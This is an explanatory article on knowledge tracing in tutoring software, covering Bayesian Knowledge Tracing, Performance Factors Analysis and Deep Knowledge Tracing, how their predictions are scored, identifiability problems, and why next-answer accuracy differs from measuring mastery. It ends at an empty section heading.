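# Is Deep Knowledge Tracing Reliable Enough for Real Tutoring Systems?

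## How tutoring systems estimate what a student knows

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that sets exercises, marks each answer or step as the student enters it, and offers hints. Many such systems divide a subject into skills, which are small units of knowledge such as adding decimals or finding the slope of a line, and keep a running estimate of how well each student knows each skill. Estimating this from the student's past responses, and updating the estimate after each answer, is called knowledge tracing. The system uses the estimate mostly to decide, after every answer, whether to set another exercise on the same skill or let the student move on.

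When a tutoring system underestimates what students know, they keep practising skills they have already learned. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which this over-practice took up to 58% of all practice in an unoptimised system. When the system overestimates, students leave a skill half learned and carry the gap into whatever builds on it. The paper also links early advancement to frustration and boredom. These errors are hard to avoid because nobody can observe knowledge directly. A student who can add decimals may still mistype the answer, and one who can't may guess it.

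Several large tutoring platforms use a rule of thumb instead of a model. They advance a student after a set number of correct answers in a row, or once the success rate over the last few attempts is high enough. Both rules discard evidence. A single typo resets a streak. A student who alternates between right and wrong for six answers has the same 50% success rate as one who gets three wrong and then three right, although the second student looks much more like someone who has just learned the skill. Knowledge tracing models are designed to weigh a student's record more sensibly.

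### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

The classic model is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT). Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University used it in a tutor that taught beginners to write short computer programs. They describe the method in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) and credit its Bayesian procedure to Atkinson (1972). Their tutor broke programming down into several hundred rules and traced the student's knowledge of each rule separately.

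BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, with nothing in between. A student who lacks the skill may pick it up at any practice opportunity. Once students have it they keep it, because the model leaves out forgetting. Four numbers describe each skill:

- **Initial knowledge** is the chance that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learning** is the chance that a student who does not know the skill acquires it at any one practice opportunity.
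- **Guess** is the chance of answering correctly without knowing the skill.
- **Slip** is the chance of answering wrongly despite knowing it.

Developers estimate these numbers beforehand from earlier students' records. In the basic version, each skill has its own four numbers, and every student starts with the same ones. The Carnegie Mellon group later adjusted them for individual students. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes a version with four extra weights per student, which the tutor re-estimates in each section of the course from the student's errors so far.

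While the student works, the tutor stores a single number per skill, the probability that the student knows it, or P(know). From that number BKT predicts the next answer:

P(correct) = P(know) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(know)) × guess

The first product covers students who know the skill and don't slip. The second covers students who don't know it and guess right. Once the answer is in, the software revises P(know) by Bayes' rule, which asks how much of the probability of that answer came from students who know the skill:

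After a correct answer: P(know | correct) = P(know) × (1 − slip) / P(correct)

After a wrong answer: P(know | wrong) = P(know) × slip / (1 − P(correct))

Then it allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise itself:

New P(know) = P(know | answer) + (1 − P(know | answer)) × learning

Suppose P(know) is 0.40, with a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. The predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If the student answers correctly, the probability that they already knew the skill is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The learning step then adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which raises P(know) to 0.79. If the student answers wrongly, P(know) drops to 0.04 / 0.52 = 0.08, because the total probability of an error was 0.52 and only 0.04 of that came from slips by students who know the skill. The learning step, which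 is the same after right and wrong answers, then raises P(know) to 0.22.

With these settings, the estimate changes quickly. A second correct answer raises it from 0.79 to just over 0.95. A student who starts with a wrong answer needs three correct answers in a row to pass 0.95, with the estimate rising to 0.62, then 0.90, then 0.98. The size of these changes depends mostly on the guess and slip values. On a multiple-choice exercise with a high guess rate, a correct answer is weak evidence, so the same sequence of answers would change P(know) much less.

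### Mastery learning and the 0.95 threshold

Tutors use P(know) to decide when a student is ready to move on. This follows the policy of mastery learning, which keeps students on a topic until they know it well. An example from before tutoring software is Keller's Personalized System of Instruction, in which students worked at their own pace through cycles of study and testing until they reached a set score. Reviews of such courses found higher average achievement. Corbett and colleagues built their tutor on a similar plan but used practice answers as the assessment instead of separate tests. Students keep solving problems until P(know) passes a mastery threshold for every skill in the section.

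Corbett and Anderson's 1992 paper set that threshold by defining a rule as mastered when the learning probability is at least 0.95. If the model and its four numbers are right, one in twenty of the students exactly at the threshold still lacks the skill. Rollinson and Brunskill (2015), in *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies*, call 0.95 the "community standard", and Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues trace it to Corbett and Anderson's work with BKT. Other researchers and platforms have used 0.8, 0.9 or a different value for each topic.

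A study reported by Corbett and colleagues provides evidence that the whole arrangement helped students. In it, 25 students worked through five sections of the programming tutor to the 0.95 criterion, doing the 38 required problems plus an average of 29 extra ones that the tutor chose. On the tests, 56% of them reached "A" level, or 90% correct, compared with 24% of the 21 students who did only the required problems. The study supports mastery learning as a package, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from BKT's estimates and how much from the extra practice.

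A tutor with a mastery threshold also needs a rule for moving on students who don't reach it. Plain BKT implies that every student will master every skill given enough exercises, but real students sometimes get stuck, and class time is limited. In the high-school mathematics courses that used the Carnegie Mellon tutors, students had only about 25 to 45 hours a year at the computer, so the developers capped the number of problems in each section. Students who mastered every skill "graduated" from the section, and students who hit the cap moved on anyway. At the group's research site in Pittsburgh, the graduation rate averaged 18% per section in one school year, so most students moved on because they hit the cap. BKT's estimates still affected which problems those students saw.

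### Performance Factors Analysis

Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) drops the hidden state and predicts the next answer from counts. Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, proposed it partly because standard knowledge tracing had no established way to treat a step that calls on more than one skill. In the form that Rollinson and Brunskill use, the chance of a correct answer is

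P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), with m = α + β + μs + ρf

Here s and f count the student's past successes and failures on the skill, and μ and ρ are the weights given to each success and each failure. α is the student's general aptitude, and β is how easy or hard the skill is. The outer function converts m, which can be any number, to a value between 0 and 1. For example, using invented values, if α + β is −0.5, each success adds 0.3 and each failure adds 0.1, then four successes and two failures give m = 0.9 and a predicted chance of 0.71. A failure can raise the prediction because the student may learn from it.

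PFA ignores the order of the answers. A student who succeeds four times and then fails twice gets the same 0.71 as one who fails twice and then succeeds four times, whereas BKT would rate the second student higher. PFA also has no equivalent of P(know). It outputs only the probability of a correct answer, so a tutor must decide what predicted success rate counts as mastery before applying the usual mastery rule.

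### Deep Knowledge Tracing

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced these hand-built formulas with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The paper reported that this model, called Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT), predicted students' answers far better than BKT did. Other researchers later found a smaller difference.

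The network takes numbers as input, so the software first encodes each answer as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. With M skills, the list has 2M positions, one for each combination of a skill and a result. The position that matches the student's answer holds 1 and the rest hold 0, so a correct answer on slopes puts the 1 in a different position from a wrong one. The researchers' data from Khan Academy, an online learning site, covered 69 types of exercise, so each answer became a list of 138 numbers. For datasets with a very large number of different exercises, the researchers instead gave each combination a short random vector.

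Next the network updates its hidden state. This is another list of numbers, 200 of them in the original experiments, and it holds everything the network retains about the student so far. In the simplest version the update is

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the encoded answer, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before, and W, U and b are weights that the training process sets. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1. Piech and colleagues also used a more elaborate version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to let in and how much to pass on. It can retain something from an early answer over many later steps. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the 200 numbers. BKT has a slot labelled "knows slopes", and DKT has nothing of the kind. As *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*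 (2021) puts it, the hidden state does not explicitly give a student's level of mastery.

From the hidden state the network computes its output:

yₜ = σ(V·hₜ + c)

V and c are further weights, and the function σ maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a list of M numbers, one per skill, each giving the predicted probability that the student would answer an exercise on that skill correctly if it came next. When the data label individual exercises instead of skills, there is one number per exercise, and these must be combined to get an estimate for the skill. One answer can change the whole list. For example, a mistake on linear equations may lower the prediction for graphing them, since the two tend to go together in the training data, whereas basic BKT would change only the estimate for linear equations. DKT's main appeal is that the network can learn relations between skills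 that no expert has written down.

Training then adjusts the weights to make the predictions better, and "better" has a narrow definition. At each step the software looks up which skill the student actually met next, takes that one entry from the output list and compares it with the answer. The penalty, or loss, is

loss = −[a × ln(p) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the student answers correctly and 1.61 if not. The software adds up these losses over all steps and all students and changes the weights to shrink the total. With 69 skills, the other 68 entries at that step cost nothing, whatever their values. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, point out that the unscored entries can include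 the one for the skill the student has just answered. If the next exercise is on something else, the loss at that step places no direct check on how the prediction for the practised skill responded to the answer.

### Memory and attention models

Later deep models mostly change how the network stores and retrieves a student's history. *Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced DKVMN, a model that splits DKT's single hidden state into two tables. The key table has a row for each underlying concept and stays fixed after training. The value table has a matching row for the student's current state on each concept, and it changes with every answer. When an exercise comes up, the model compares it with the keys and assigns weights that add up to 1, say 0.7 on one concept and 0.3 on another. It reads the value rows in those proportions,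 adds information about the exercise to account for its difficulty, and predicts the answer. Afterwards it partly erases the same rows and writes in new content, again in proportion to the weights. The model learns the concepts during training, so a row may not match any skill a teacher would name.

Attention models use the full list of a student's past answers for each prediction instead of keeping a running memory. *A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing* (Pandey and Karypis, 2019) proposed SAKT, the first of these models covered here. SAKT weights each earlier answer by its relevance to the next exercise and predicts from the weighted mixture. In one example from the paper, where the next exercise was on ordering integers, the model gave a weight of 0.61 to an earlier answer about ordering positive decimals, 0.21 to one about intercepts and only 0.09 to one about multiplying whole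 numbers. AKT, from *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (2020), reduces the weights of more distant answers to roughly approximate forgetting. It also represents each question partly by its own difficulty, an idea from the Rasch model in educational testing, so it can distinguish between questions on the same skill. SAINT, from *Towards an Appropriate Query, Key, and Value Computation for Knowledge Tracing* (2020), processes the sequence of exercises in an encoder and the sequence of responses in a decoder, and connects the two by attention.

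DKT produces predictions for all skills at once. DKVMN and SAKT take the next exercise as an input and return a single probability of a correct answer, so a tutoring system that needs a complete profile of a student has to query the model once per skill. Both models are trained to minimise the same loss as DKT, calculated on the student's actual next answers.

### How researchers score the predictions

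Researchers usually compare models by training them on some students' records, running them on other students' records and checking each predicted probability against the answer that followed. This next-response accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the measures do not always agree.

The most common metric for these models is AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUC therefore depends only on how the model ranks the responses. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

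Log-loss is the average of the penalty that DKT minimises in training. The penalty is large for confident mistakes. If the prediction is 0.99 and the answer is wrong, the penalty is 4.6, about seven times the penalty for a prediction of 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so the penalty for a single response is never more than 1. Some papers report its square root as root mean squared error. Lower is better for both measures, and both depend on the ranking and the actual size of the probabilities.

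Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual rates of correct answers. A model is well calibrated if students correctly answer about 80% of the questions to which it gave an 80% chance, about 30% of those to which it gave a 30% chance, and so on. To measure the error, researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They calculate the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

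A small invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model gives five responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 of being correct, and the first, second and fourth are correct. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, the model ranks five properly and fails only where 0.6 meets 0.7, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every prediction, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10, doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. The table also includes a model that gives every response 0.60, the overall share of correct answers. Five responses are too few to divide into bins, so the calibration error is calculated for all five as one group.

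| Measure | Original predictions | Every prediction halved | 0.60 for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

On log-loss and Brier score, the halved predictions are slightly worse than the lazy model's and no better than predicting 0.5 every time, but their AUC is as good as that of the original predictions. The lazy model is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions do not distinguish one student from another.

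Halving all of a model's predicted probabilities doesn't change how it ranks responses, so its AUC stays the same and a researcher could still use AUC to compare it with another model. But a tutor that moves students to the next skill only when the predicted probability reaches a fixed threshold of 0.8 would keep every student on the first skill forever, because no halved probability can exceed 0.5.

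## Why predicting the next answer is not the same as measuring mastery

A developer could fix the halved predictions in that example by doubling them. The tutor would then have accurate probabilities of a correct answer, but it would still have to determine whether the student knows the skill. Students sometimes guess correctly, so two students with the same chance of success can differ in how well they know the skill.

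### One prediction, different amounts of knowledge

BKT makes the difference easy to calculate because it keeps knowledge and performance apart. Solving its prediction formula for P(know) gives

P(know) = (P(correct) − guess) / (1 − slip − guess)

When the predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.80 and the slip rate is 0.10, P(know) depends on the guess rate. On a true-or-false question, where the guess rate is 0.50, P(know) is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the student has to type a number and the guess rate is only 0.05, P(know) is 0.75 / 0.85 = 0.88. One in four students with this prediction would lack the skill on the true-or-false question, compared with about one in eight when they type the answer.

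Slips also cap the predicted probability of a correct answer at 1 − slip, even for a student who certainly knows the skill. On fiddly questions with a slip rate of 0.25, a tutor that required a prediction of 0.80 would never let anyone advance. On true-or-false questions with a slip rate of 0.02, the same requirement would pass students whose P(know) is only 0.63.

DKT outputs P(correct) and nothing that corresponds to P(know), guess or slip. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) had to convert BKT's mastery estimate into the chance of a correct answer, which DKT outputs directly, before scoring BKT's predictions. If a skill has both true-or-false and typed questions, DKT's single output for the skill blends the chances of answering each type correctly, in proportions that depend on the mix in the training data. Deep models that take the specific question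 into account can avoid this blending, but their output is still the chance of a correct answer.

For a single skill with one type of question, this is a fairly small problem. Guess and slip stay constant, so P(know) and P(correct) rank students in the same order. A developer who knew the two rates could convert the usual P(know) threshold of 0.95 into a threshold for P(correct). With a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20, it is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865. The problem becomes serious when a tutor applies one cut-off to many skills, or when nobody knows the rates.

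The way students practise can also change their performance and their knowledge by different amounts. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that used BKT to look for this. In a reading tutor, help raised the learning rate and affected immediate performance by changing how often children guessed correctly. In arithmetic exercises with colour and spacing cues, some versions improved immediate performance and others improved long-term learning. A model that predicts only the next answer does not represent these two effects separately. However, the evidence in both studies consists of fitted BKT parameters, and researchers have argued since 2007 about whether those parameters mean what their names suggest.

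### Three explanations of one learning curve

The argument began with learning curves, which plot the average share of correct answers at students' first question on a skill, their second, and so on. BKT's version of this curve is simple enough to derive. Let K be initial knowledge and T the learning rate. At the start, a share 1 − K of the students lack the skill. Each question teaches it to a fraction T of those who still lack it, so when they reach question n the share without the skill is

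(1 − K) × (1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

If everyone knew the skill, the average would be 1 − slip. Students who lack it succeed only at the guess rate, which is lower by 1 − slip − guess. The average at question n is therefore

average correct = (1 − slip) − (1 − slip − guess)(1 − K)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

Initial knowledge and guess appear only in the product (1 − slip − guess)(1 − K). Raising the guess rate and lowering initial knowledge so that the product stays constant leaves the curve unchanged. In *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, van de Sande (2013) used this derivation to explain a puzzle that Beck and Chang (2007) had illustrated with numbers in *Identifiability*. Beck and Chang compared three sets of parameters, all with a slip rate of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.10. The lower rows of the table follow from the formulas above.

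| | Guess 0 | Guess 0.30 | Guess 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| (1 − slip − guess)(1 − K) | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Average correct at question 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Average correct at question 10 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Students who know the skill at question 10 | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Practice opportunities until 95% know it | 21 | 25 | 29 |

The curves never differ by more than about a fifth of a percentage point. The guess rate of 0.53 is high because Beck and Chang based it on a tutor that listened to children read aloud, and its speech recogniser often accepted misread words. Their practice counts are slightly higher than the formula's, at 24 for a guess rate of 0 and 32 for 0.53, but the gap is still eight. A tutor using the parameters with a guess rate of 0 would stop eight questions earlier than one using those with 0.53, and no amount of data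 on average performance could show which was right.

### What individual answer sequences add

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that this was not an identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values could produce the full pattern of data it describes. BKT describes individual students' sequences of answers, and an average curve omits most of that information. Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing result about hidden Markov models, the family that BKT belongs to, to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Van de Sande had also concluded that the full model needs all four parameters, as long as the data include both right and wrong answers.

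Sequences of answers help distinguish the three parameter sets in the table. With a guess rate of 0, every student who answers the first question correctly knows the skill, so 95% of them also get the second one right, compared with 15% of those who got the first one wrong. With a guess rate of 0.30, the figures are 74% and 39%. With 0.53, they are 58% and 57%, because almost nobody knows the skill at the start and the first answer is mostly luck. A researcher with a few hundred students' records could easily tell the three sets apart.

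This helps the case for next-answer prediction. Testing how well each set of parameters predicts a student's second answer from their first would favour the right set, even though all three fit the average curve equally well. Beck and Chang's strongest claim, that there is no statistical reason to prefer one set over another, is therefore true only of averages, not of individual records.

But the theorem applies when students learn the way BKT describes. Real students forget, and they may acquire a skill gradually instead of all at once. The best-fitting parameters can then be unique without representing what their names suggest. Doroudi and Brunskill call this semantic model degeneracy, and produced it by fitting BKT to data generated by other models of learning. A fitted "slip" rate might, for example, include mistakes students make because they have forgotten the skill.

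Beck and Chang's own data show how wrong the parameters can be in practice. They had records of 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words with the reading tutor in one school year. They treated each of 3,532 different words as a skill and fitted BKT twice, once in the ordinary way and once with prior distributions that pulled the parameters towards plausible values. On children left out of the fitting, AUC was 0.614 without the priors and 0.620 with them. Yet the ordinary fit implied that children would need 22,313 practice opportunities to master the word "twist", while the fit with priors implied 15. The ordinary fit also gave 918 words a learning rate of 0.002 or less, and the fit with priors gave no word a rate that low.

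A difference of 0.006 in AUC would look negligible in a benchmark table, but a tutor that relied on the ordinary fit would never stop giving students practice on "twist". Beck and Chang also had some outside evidence that the fit with priors was better. Children should start out knowing common words more often than rare ones, and word frequency explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge with the priors but only 1% without them. The priors were the same for every word, so they did not build in this relationship.

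Developers can rule out some bad parameters in advance. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, note that the usual fitting procedure can settle on very different parameter sets that fit equally well, and that some of these imply that students who lack a skill answer better than students who have it. They require guess + slip to be no more than 1, so that a correct answer never lowers P(know). They also require initial knowledge to be high enough that a wrong answer lowers it:

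initial knowledge > (1 − guess) × learning / (1 − slip − guess)

Beck and Chang's set with a guess rate of 0.53 breaks this second requirement. The right-hand side is 0.11 and initial knowledge is 0.01, so a wrong first answer raises P(know) from 0.01 to about 0.10. Whether that should disqualify the set is debatable, because a child who misreads an unfamiliar word and then hears it read correctly may well know it better afterwards. The set with a guess rate of 0.30 passes, and the set with a guess rate of 0 would pass if that rate were 0.01, so constraints like these can rule out absurd parameter sets but can't identify the true one.

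The same difficulty affects models with more realistic assumptions. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, built a model in which knowledge grows with practice and decays at a separate forgetting rate for each topic. They recovered the true parameters almost perfectly from simulated students whose schedules included rests and separate practice on each topic. On real tutoring logs, the fitted forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty, which many researchers would take as a sign that the model had measured forgetting.

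The model had not learned real forgetting rates. Forgetting depends on order and time, but the correlation persisted when the answers were scrambled, and it didn't depend on the real times between them. A BKT baseline matched the correlation, and a version with a single forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers just as accurately. The paper's explanation is that under steady practice the model's estimate of knowledge settles at gain / (gain + forgetting), where gain is the effect of practice. With a gain of 0.3, a forgetting rate of 0.1 gives 0.75 and a rate of 0.3 gives 0.50. The fitting procedure can therefore match a low success rate on a hard topic by raising its forgetting rate, even if nobody forgets anything. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ordinary logs lack the breaks and isolated practice needed to estimate the real rates.

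PFA has a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* compares it with the Additive Factors Model, a simpler regression that counts how often a student has practised a skill without separating successes from failures. PFA often predicts better, but its weights are harder to interpret. A past success may mean that the student learned something from the exercise or that they already knew the skill, and the weight on successes mixes the two. But on 27 real datasets, revised versions of both models with more interpretable parameters also predicted better. In one simulated setting in Čechák and Pelánek's *Better Model, Worse Predictions*, however, a model with the correct parameter values predicted less accurately than models with wrong ones.

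P(know) is a poor standard for judging DKT because a BKT model, like DKT, can predict well and still be badly wrong about knowledge. But BKT's errors are easier to spot. Anyone can see that a word shouldn't take 22,313 attempts to learn, or that a guess rate of 0.53 is too high for typed answers. DKT's 200 hidden numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell in the same way that a particular one is implausible.

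### Predictions that training never scores

Another problem is that DKT's training loss includes only the prediction for the next skill at each step. For a student who gives 50 answers in a course with 69 skills, the network produces 3,450 predictions, but only 49 count toward the loss. Standard accuracy tests check only those same predictions, so they can't reveal errors in the rest. DKVMN and SAKT predict one exercise at a time, so they don't produce the other predictions during training.

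In data that Yeung and Yeung studied from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, students often went straight from ordering decimals to ordering fractions. Students got a decimals question wrong just before a fractions question 448 times, and in 367 of those cases they got the fractions question wrong too. A network can therefore reduce its loss by learning to lower the predicted chance of a correct fractions answer after a mistake on decimals. The loss at that step doesn't include the prediction for decimals, so that prediction can rise even though the student just got a decimals question wrong. Yeung and Yeung saw this happen in a trained model.

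The two skills seem to go together, so a mistake on either should lower the network's prediction for both. Of 451 wrong answers on fractions, 361 (80%) came just before a wrong answer on decimals, compared with 82% in the opposite order. These similar rates don't support the idea that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions and that a mistake on decimals therefore matters more for fractions than the reverse.

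Training still shapes the unscored predictions. Each skill's output has its own weights, which training adjusts whenever any student's next question tests that skill. When students practice skills in many different orders, the network gets plenty of feedback about each skill after many kinds of history. Its predictions should be good in situations that are common in the training data and less dependable in those that are rare or missing.

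A tutor's logs can lack the data needed to test predictions at the moment it decides to advance a student. Suppose a tutor moves students on after three correct answers in a row. Its logs then contain no case in which a student answers three questions correctly and immediately gets a fourth on the same skill, so researchers can't use them to train or test a DKT model's prediction at that point. A review question a week later gives some evidence, but by then the student has practised other things and may have forgotten some of the first skill.

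BKT lacks the same observations, but as long as guess + slip is below 1, its formulas prevent another correct answer from lowering P(know), even for a history that isn't in the training data. The estimate may still be too high or too low. DKT has no such guarantee, so a developer has to check separately how it behaves on these missing histories, ideally by giving some students extra questions after they would normally have moved on.

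### How the tutor's choices affect the test data

The missing fourth question is an example of a broader problem. A tutoring system affects the data that researchers later use to evaluate it. Suppose half of a class answers 90% of questions correctly and the other half answers 40% correctly, for a class average of 65%. If the tutor lets the stronger half move on after three questions, the average at question four drops to 40%, even though no student has got worse.

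In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek studied a version of this problem in which the model chooses each question. They simulated 5,000 students and 200 questions divided between two skills. Each student had a fixed ability on each skill, and the chance of a correct answer depended on that ability and the question's difficulty. The simulated tutor gave each student 50 questions, each chosen so that the student's predicted chance of answering correctly was close to a target.

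They ran the tutor with several models in turn, each time also recording what the other models would have predicted. Two of the models differed only in their skill maps, which assign each question to a skill. Both used the Elo system, originally used to rate chess players, which adjusts its estimates of the student's ability and the question's difficulty after every answer. One map was correct, and the other assigned 50 of the 200 questions to the wrong skill.

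The correct map gave better predictions than the wrong one when other models chose the questions, but the two maps had nearly the same error when the model with the wrong map chose them. A researcher with only the logs from the tutor that used the wrong map could reasonably have concluded that the 50 mistakes made no difference.

Choosing questions well also made it harder to tell the models apart. The simulation included an ideal model that had access to every student's true chance of success. When this model chose the questions, all the models had their highest errors and their scores were closest together. Even a model that gave the same prediction every time did about as well as the rest. This happened because a good tutor matches the difficulty of questions to each student. If a student always has, say, a 70% chance of answering correctly, then predicting 70% every time is hard to beat.

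The models with those similar scores differed in how closely their choice of questions matched the ideal model's. Nižnan and colleagues counted how many of the 50 questions each model chose for a student were also among the ideal model's 50. The average was 30.4 for the Elo model with the correct map, 28.5 with the wrong map and 24.2 for an Elo model that ignored skills. Choosing at random gave 12.5. They also added a little noise to the ideal model's estimates and found that its choice of questions changed substantially before its prediction error had risen by much.

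The simulation shows that a tutor's choice of questions can hide its model's mistakes, but not how often this happens in real systems. It didn't include DKT, and the simulated students didn't learn while they practised. Overlap with the ideal set is only a rough measure of teaching quality, because two different questions on the same skill may be equally useful. The problem still applies to any model that helps choose the questions. Asking some questions at random gives researchers data without this bias, although students may then spend time on questions that are too easy or too hard.

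### Mastery as future performance

Nobody can observe knowledge, so on the opposing view, saying that a student has mastered adding decimals just means that they will add decimals correctly when they need to. A model that predicts this accurately would then have measured mastery, whether or not it contains a parameter called "know". The arguments about guess rates and hidden states would concern only the model's internal details.

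Prediction error did help identify the true skill structure when the tutor wasn't choosing the questions. In another part of their study, Nižnan and colleagues had every simulated student answer every question in random order, and they compared many skill maps. Maps with lower prediction error tended to be more accurate, and even very small differences in error were informative when they were statistically significant.

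Better predictions have also led to better teaching. In *Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data*, Liu and Koedinger describe a geometry tutor with a skill called "compose-by-addition". Students' error rate on this skill rose and fell with practice instead of declining steadily, so researchers suspected that the label covered several skills. Splitting it into three improved the predictions, and the researchers redesigned the tutor to teach the new skills. They then gave half the students the revised unit and half the original. Students who used the revised unit gained more from pretest to posttest on the skills it targeted. This success depended on people working out why the new model predicted better, which would have been harder with a network that has no labelled skills.

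The view is sound if "future performance" includes the tasks that matter. A student may have a 90% chance of solving the next problem, which looks like the last one and comes a few seconds later, but only a 60% chance of solving it in three weeks and a 50% chance of recognising that a word problem calls for the same method. A tutor would therefore be wrong to treat a prediction of 0.90 for the next problem as mastery, even though the prediction is correct. Plain BKT has the same limitation. It leaves out forgetting, so a P(know) of 0.95 in June implies at least 0.95 in September.

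Most evaluations don't cover these later and less familiar tasks. Liu and Koedinger note that researchers usually test models on students' answers during practice and much less often on posttests. Researchers also usually assign students to training and test groups at random. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that this measures how well a model works for new students from the same cohort, platform and period, but not how well it predicts answers from after the training data end. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) used five academic years of data and found that all four types of model could lose accuracy on newer data, with BKT the most stable and attention models declining much faster.

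Testing a model on data from later years still wouldn't show whether students retain what they have practised. To measure retention, researchers need to save the model's estimate when a student stops practising a skill, then compare it with the student's answers weeks later to questions the tutor hasn't used.

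## What benchmark comparisons show about prediction accuracy

The case for deep models began with their accuracy in predicting a student's next response, which is an incomplete test of a tutor's model. Deep models predict better than older models on many datasets, but their lead is much smaller than the first reports suggested. The lead also depends on how researchers clean the data, which older model they use for comparison, and how much of the student's record each model receives.

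### The 2015 result and its corrections

In 2015, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT on ASSISTments data, compared with 0.67 for their own run of BKT and 0.69 for the best published BKT result. DKT became famous for this "25% gain", the rise from 0.69 to 0.86.

Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, ran BKT on the same training and test data and got an AUC of 0.73. They suspected that Piech and colleagues had scored the two models differently. A researcher can pool the responses on all skills and calculate one AUC, or calculate an AUC for each skill and average them. Pooling usually gives a higher score, because ranking easy skills above hard ones raises the pooled AUC.

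Pooling responses from all skills can give a higher AUC than calculating AUC for each skill and averaging the results. Suppose students answer 90% of questions correctly on one skill and 40% on another, with 100 responses on each. A model that always predicts 0.90 on the first skill and 0.40 on the second makes the same prediction for every student within a skill, so its average AUC across the skills is 0.50, but its pooled AUC is 0.77. The code that Piech and colleagues released pools the responses for DKT, while the AUC of 0.67 they reported for BKT is close to what Khajah and colleagues got by averaging across skills, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

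This difference in scoring explained about a third of the original gap. Adding forgetting to BKT raised its AUC to 0.83 and closed another half. In this version, students who know a skill have a small chance of losing it at every question, including questions on other skills, so recent answers count for more. Khajah and colleagues suggest that recent answers matter partly because attention drifts, and a student who was distracted on the last question is probably still distracted. A model that picks this up will predict the next answer better, but it won't measure mastery any better, because the distracted student hasn't lost the skill.

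Khajah and colleagues also gave BKT an estimate of each student's general ability and let the software regroup exercises into skills. With all three additions, BKT scored 0.75 on data from a college engineering course, where DKT scored 0.76. On a set of Spanish exercises, BKT scored 0.85 and DKT scored 0.84. They concluded that DKT succeeded because it was flexible, not because it discovered hidden structure. With 50 skills, DKT has roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 200 for basic BKT. They also credited DKT with reaching this level without anyone having to work out what BKT lacked.

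*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, by Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, describes two other corrections from 2016. Wilson and colleagues showed that DKT could also lose to Bayesian versions of item response theory, which predicts an answer from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Xiong and colleagues found that DKT's lead over BKT and PFA shrank once they corrected for duplicate rows in the public ASSISTments file and for Piech and colleagues' misreading of its format.

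### How answers leak into a model's input

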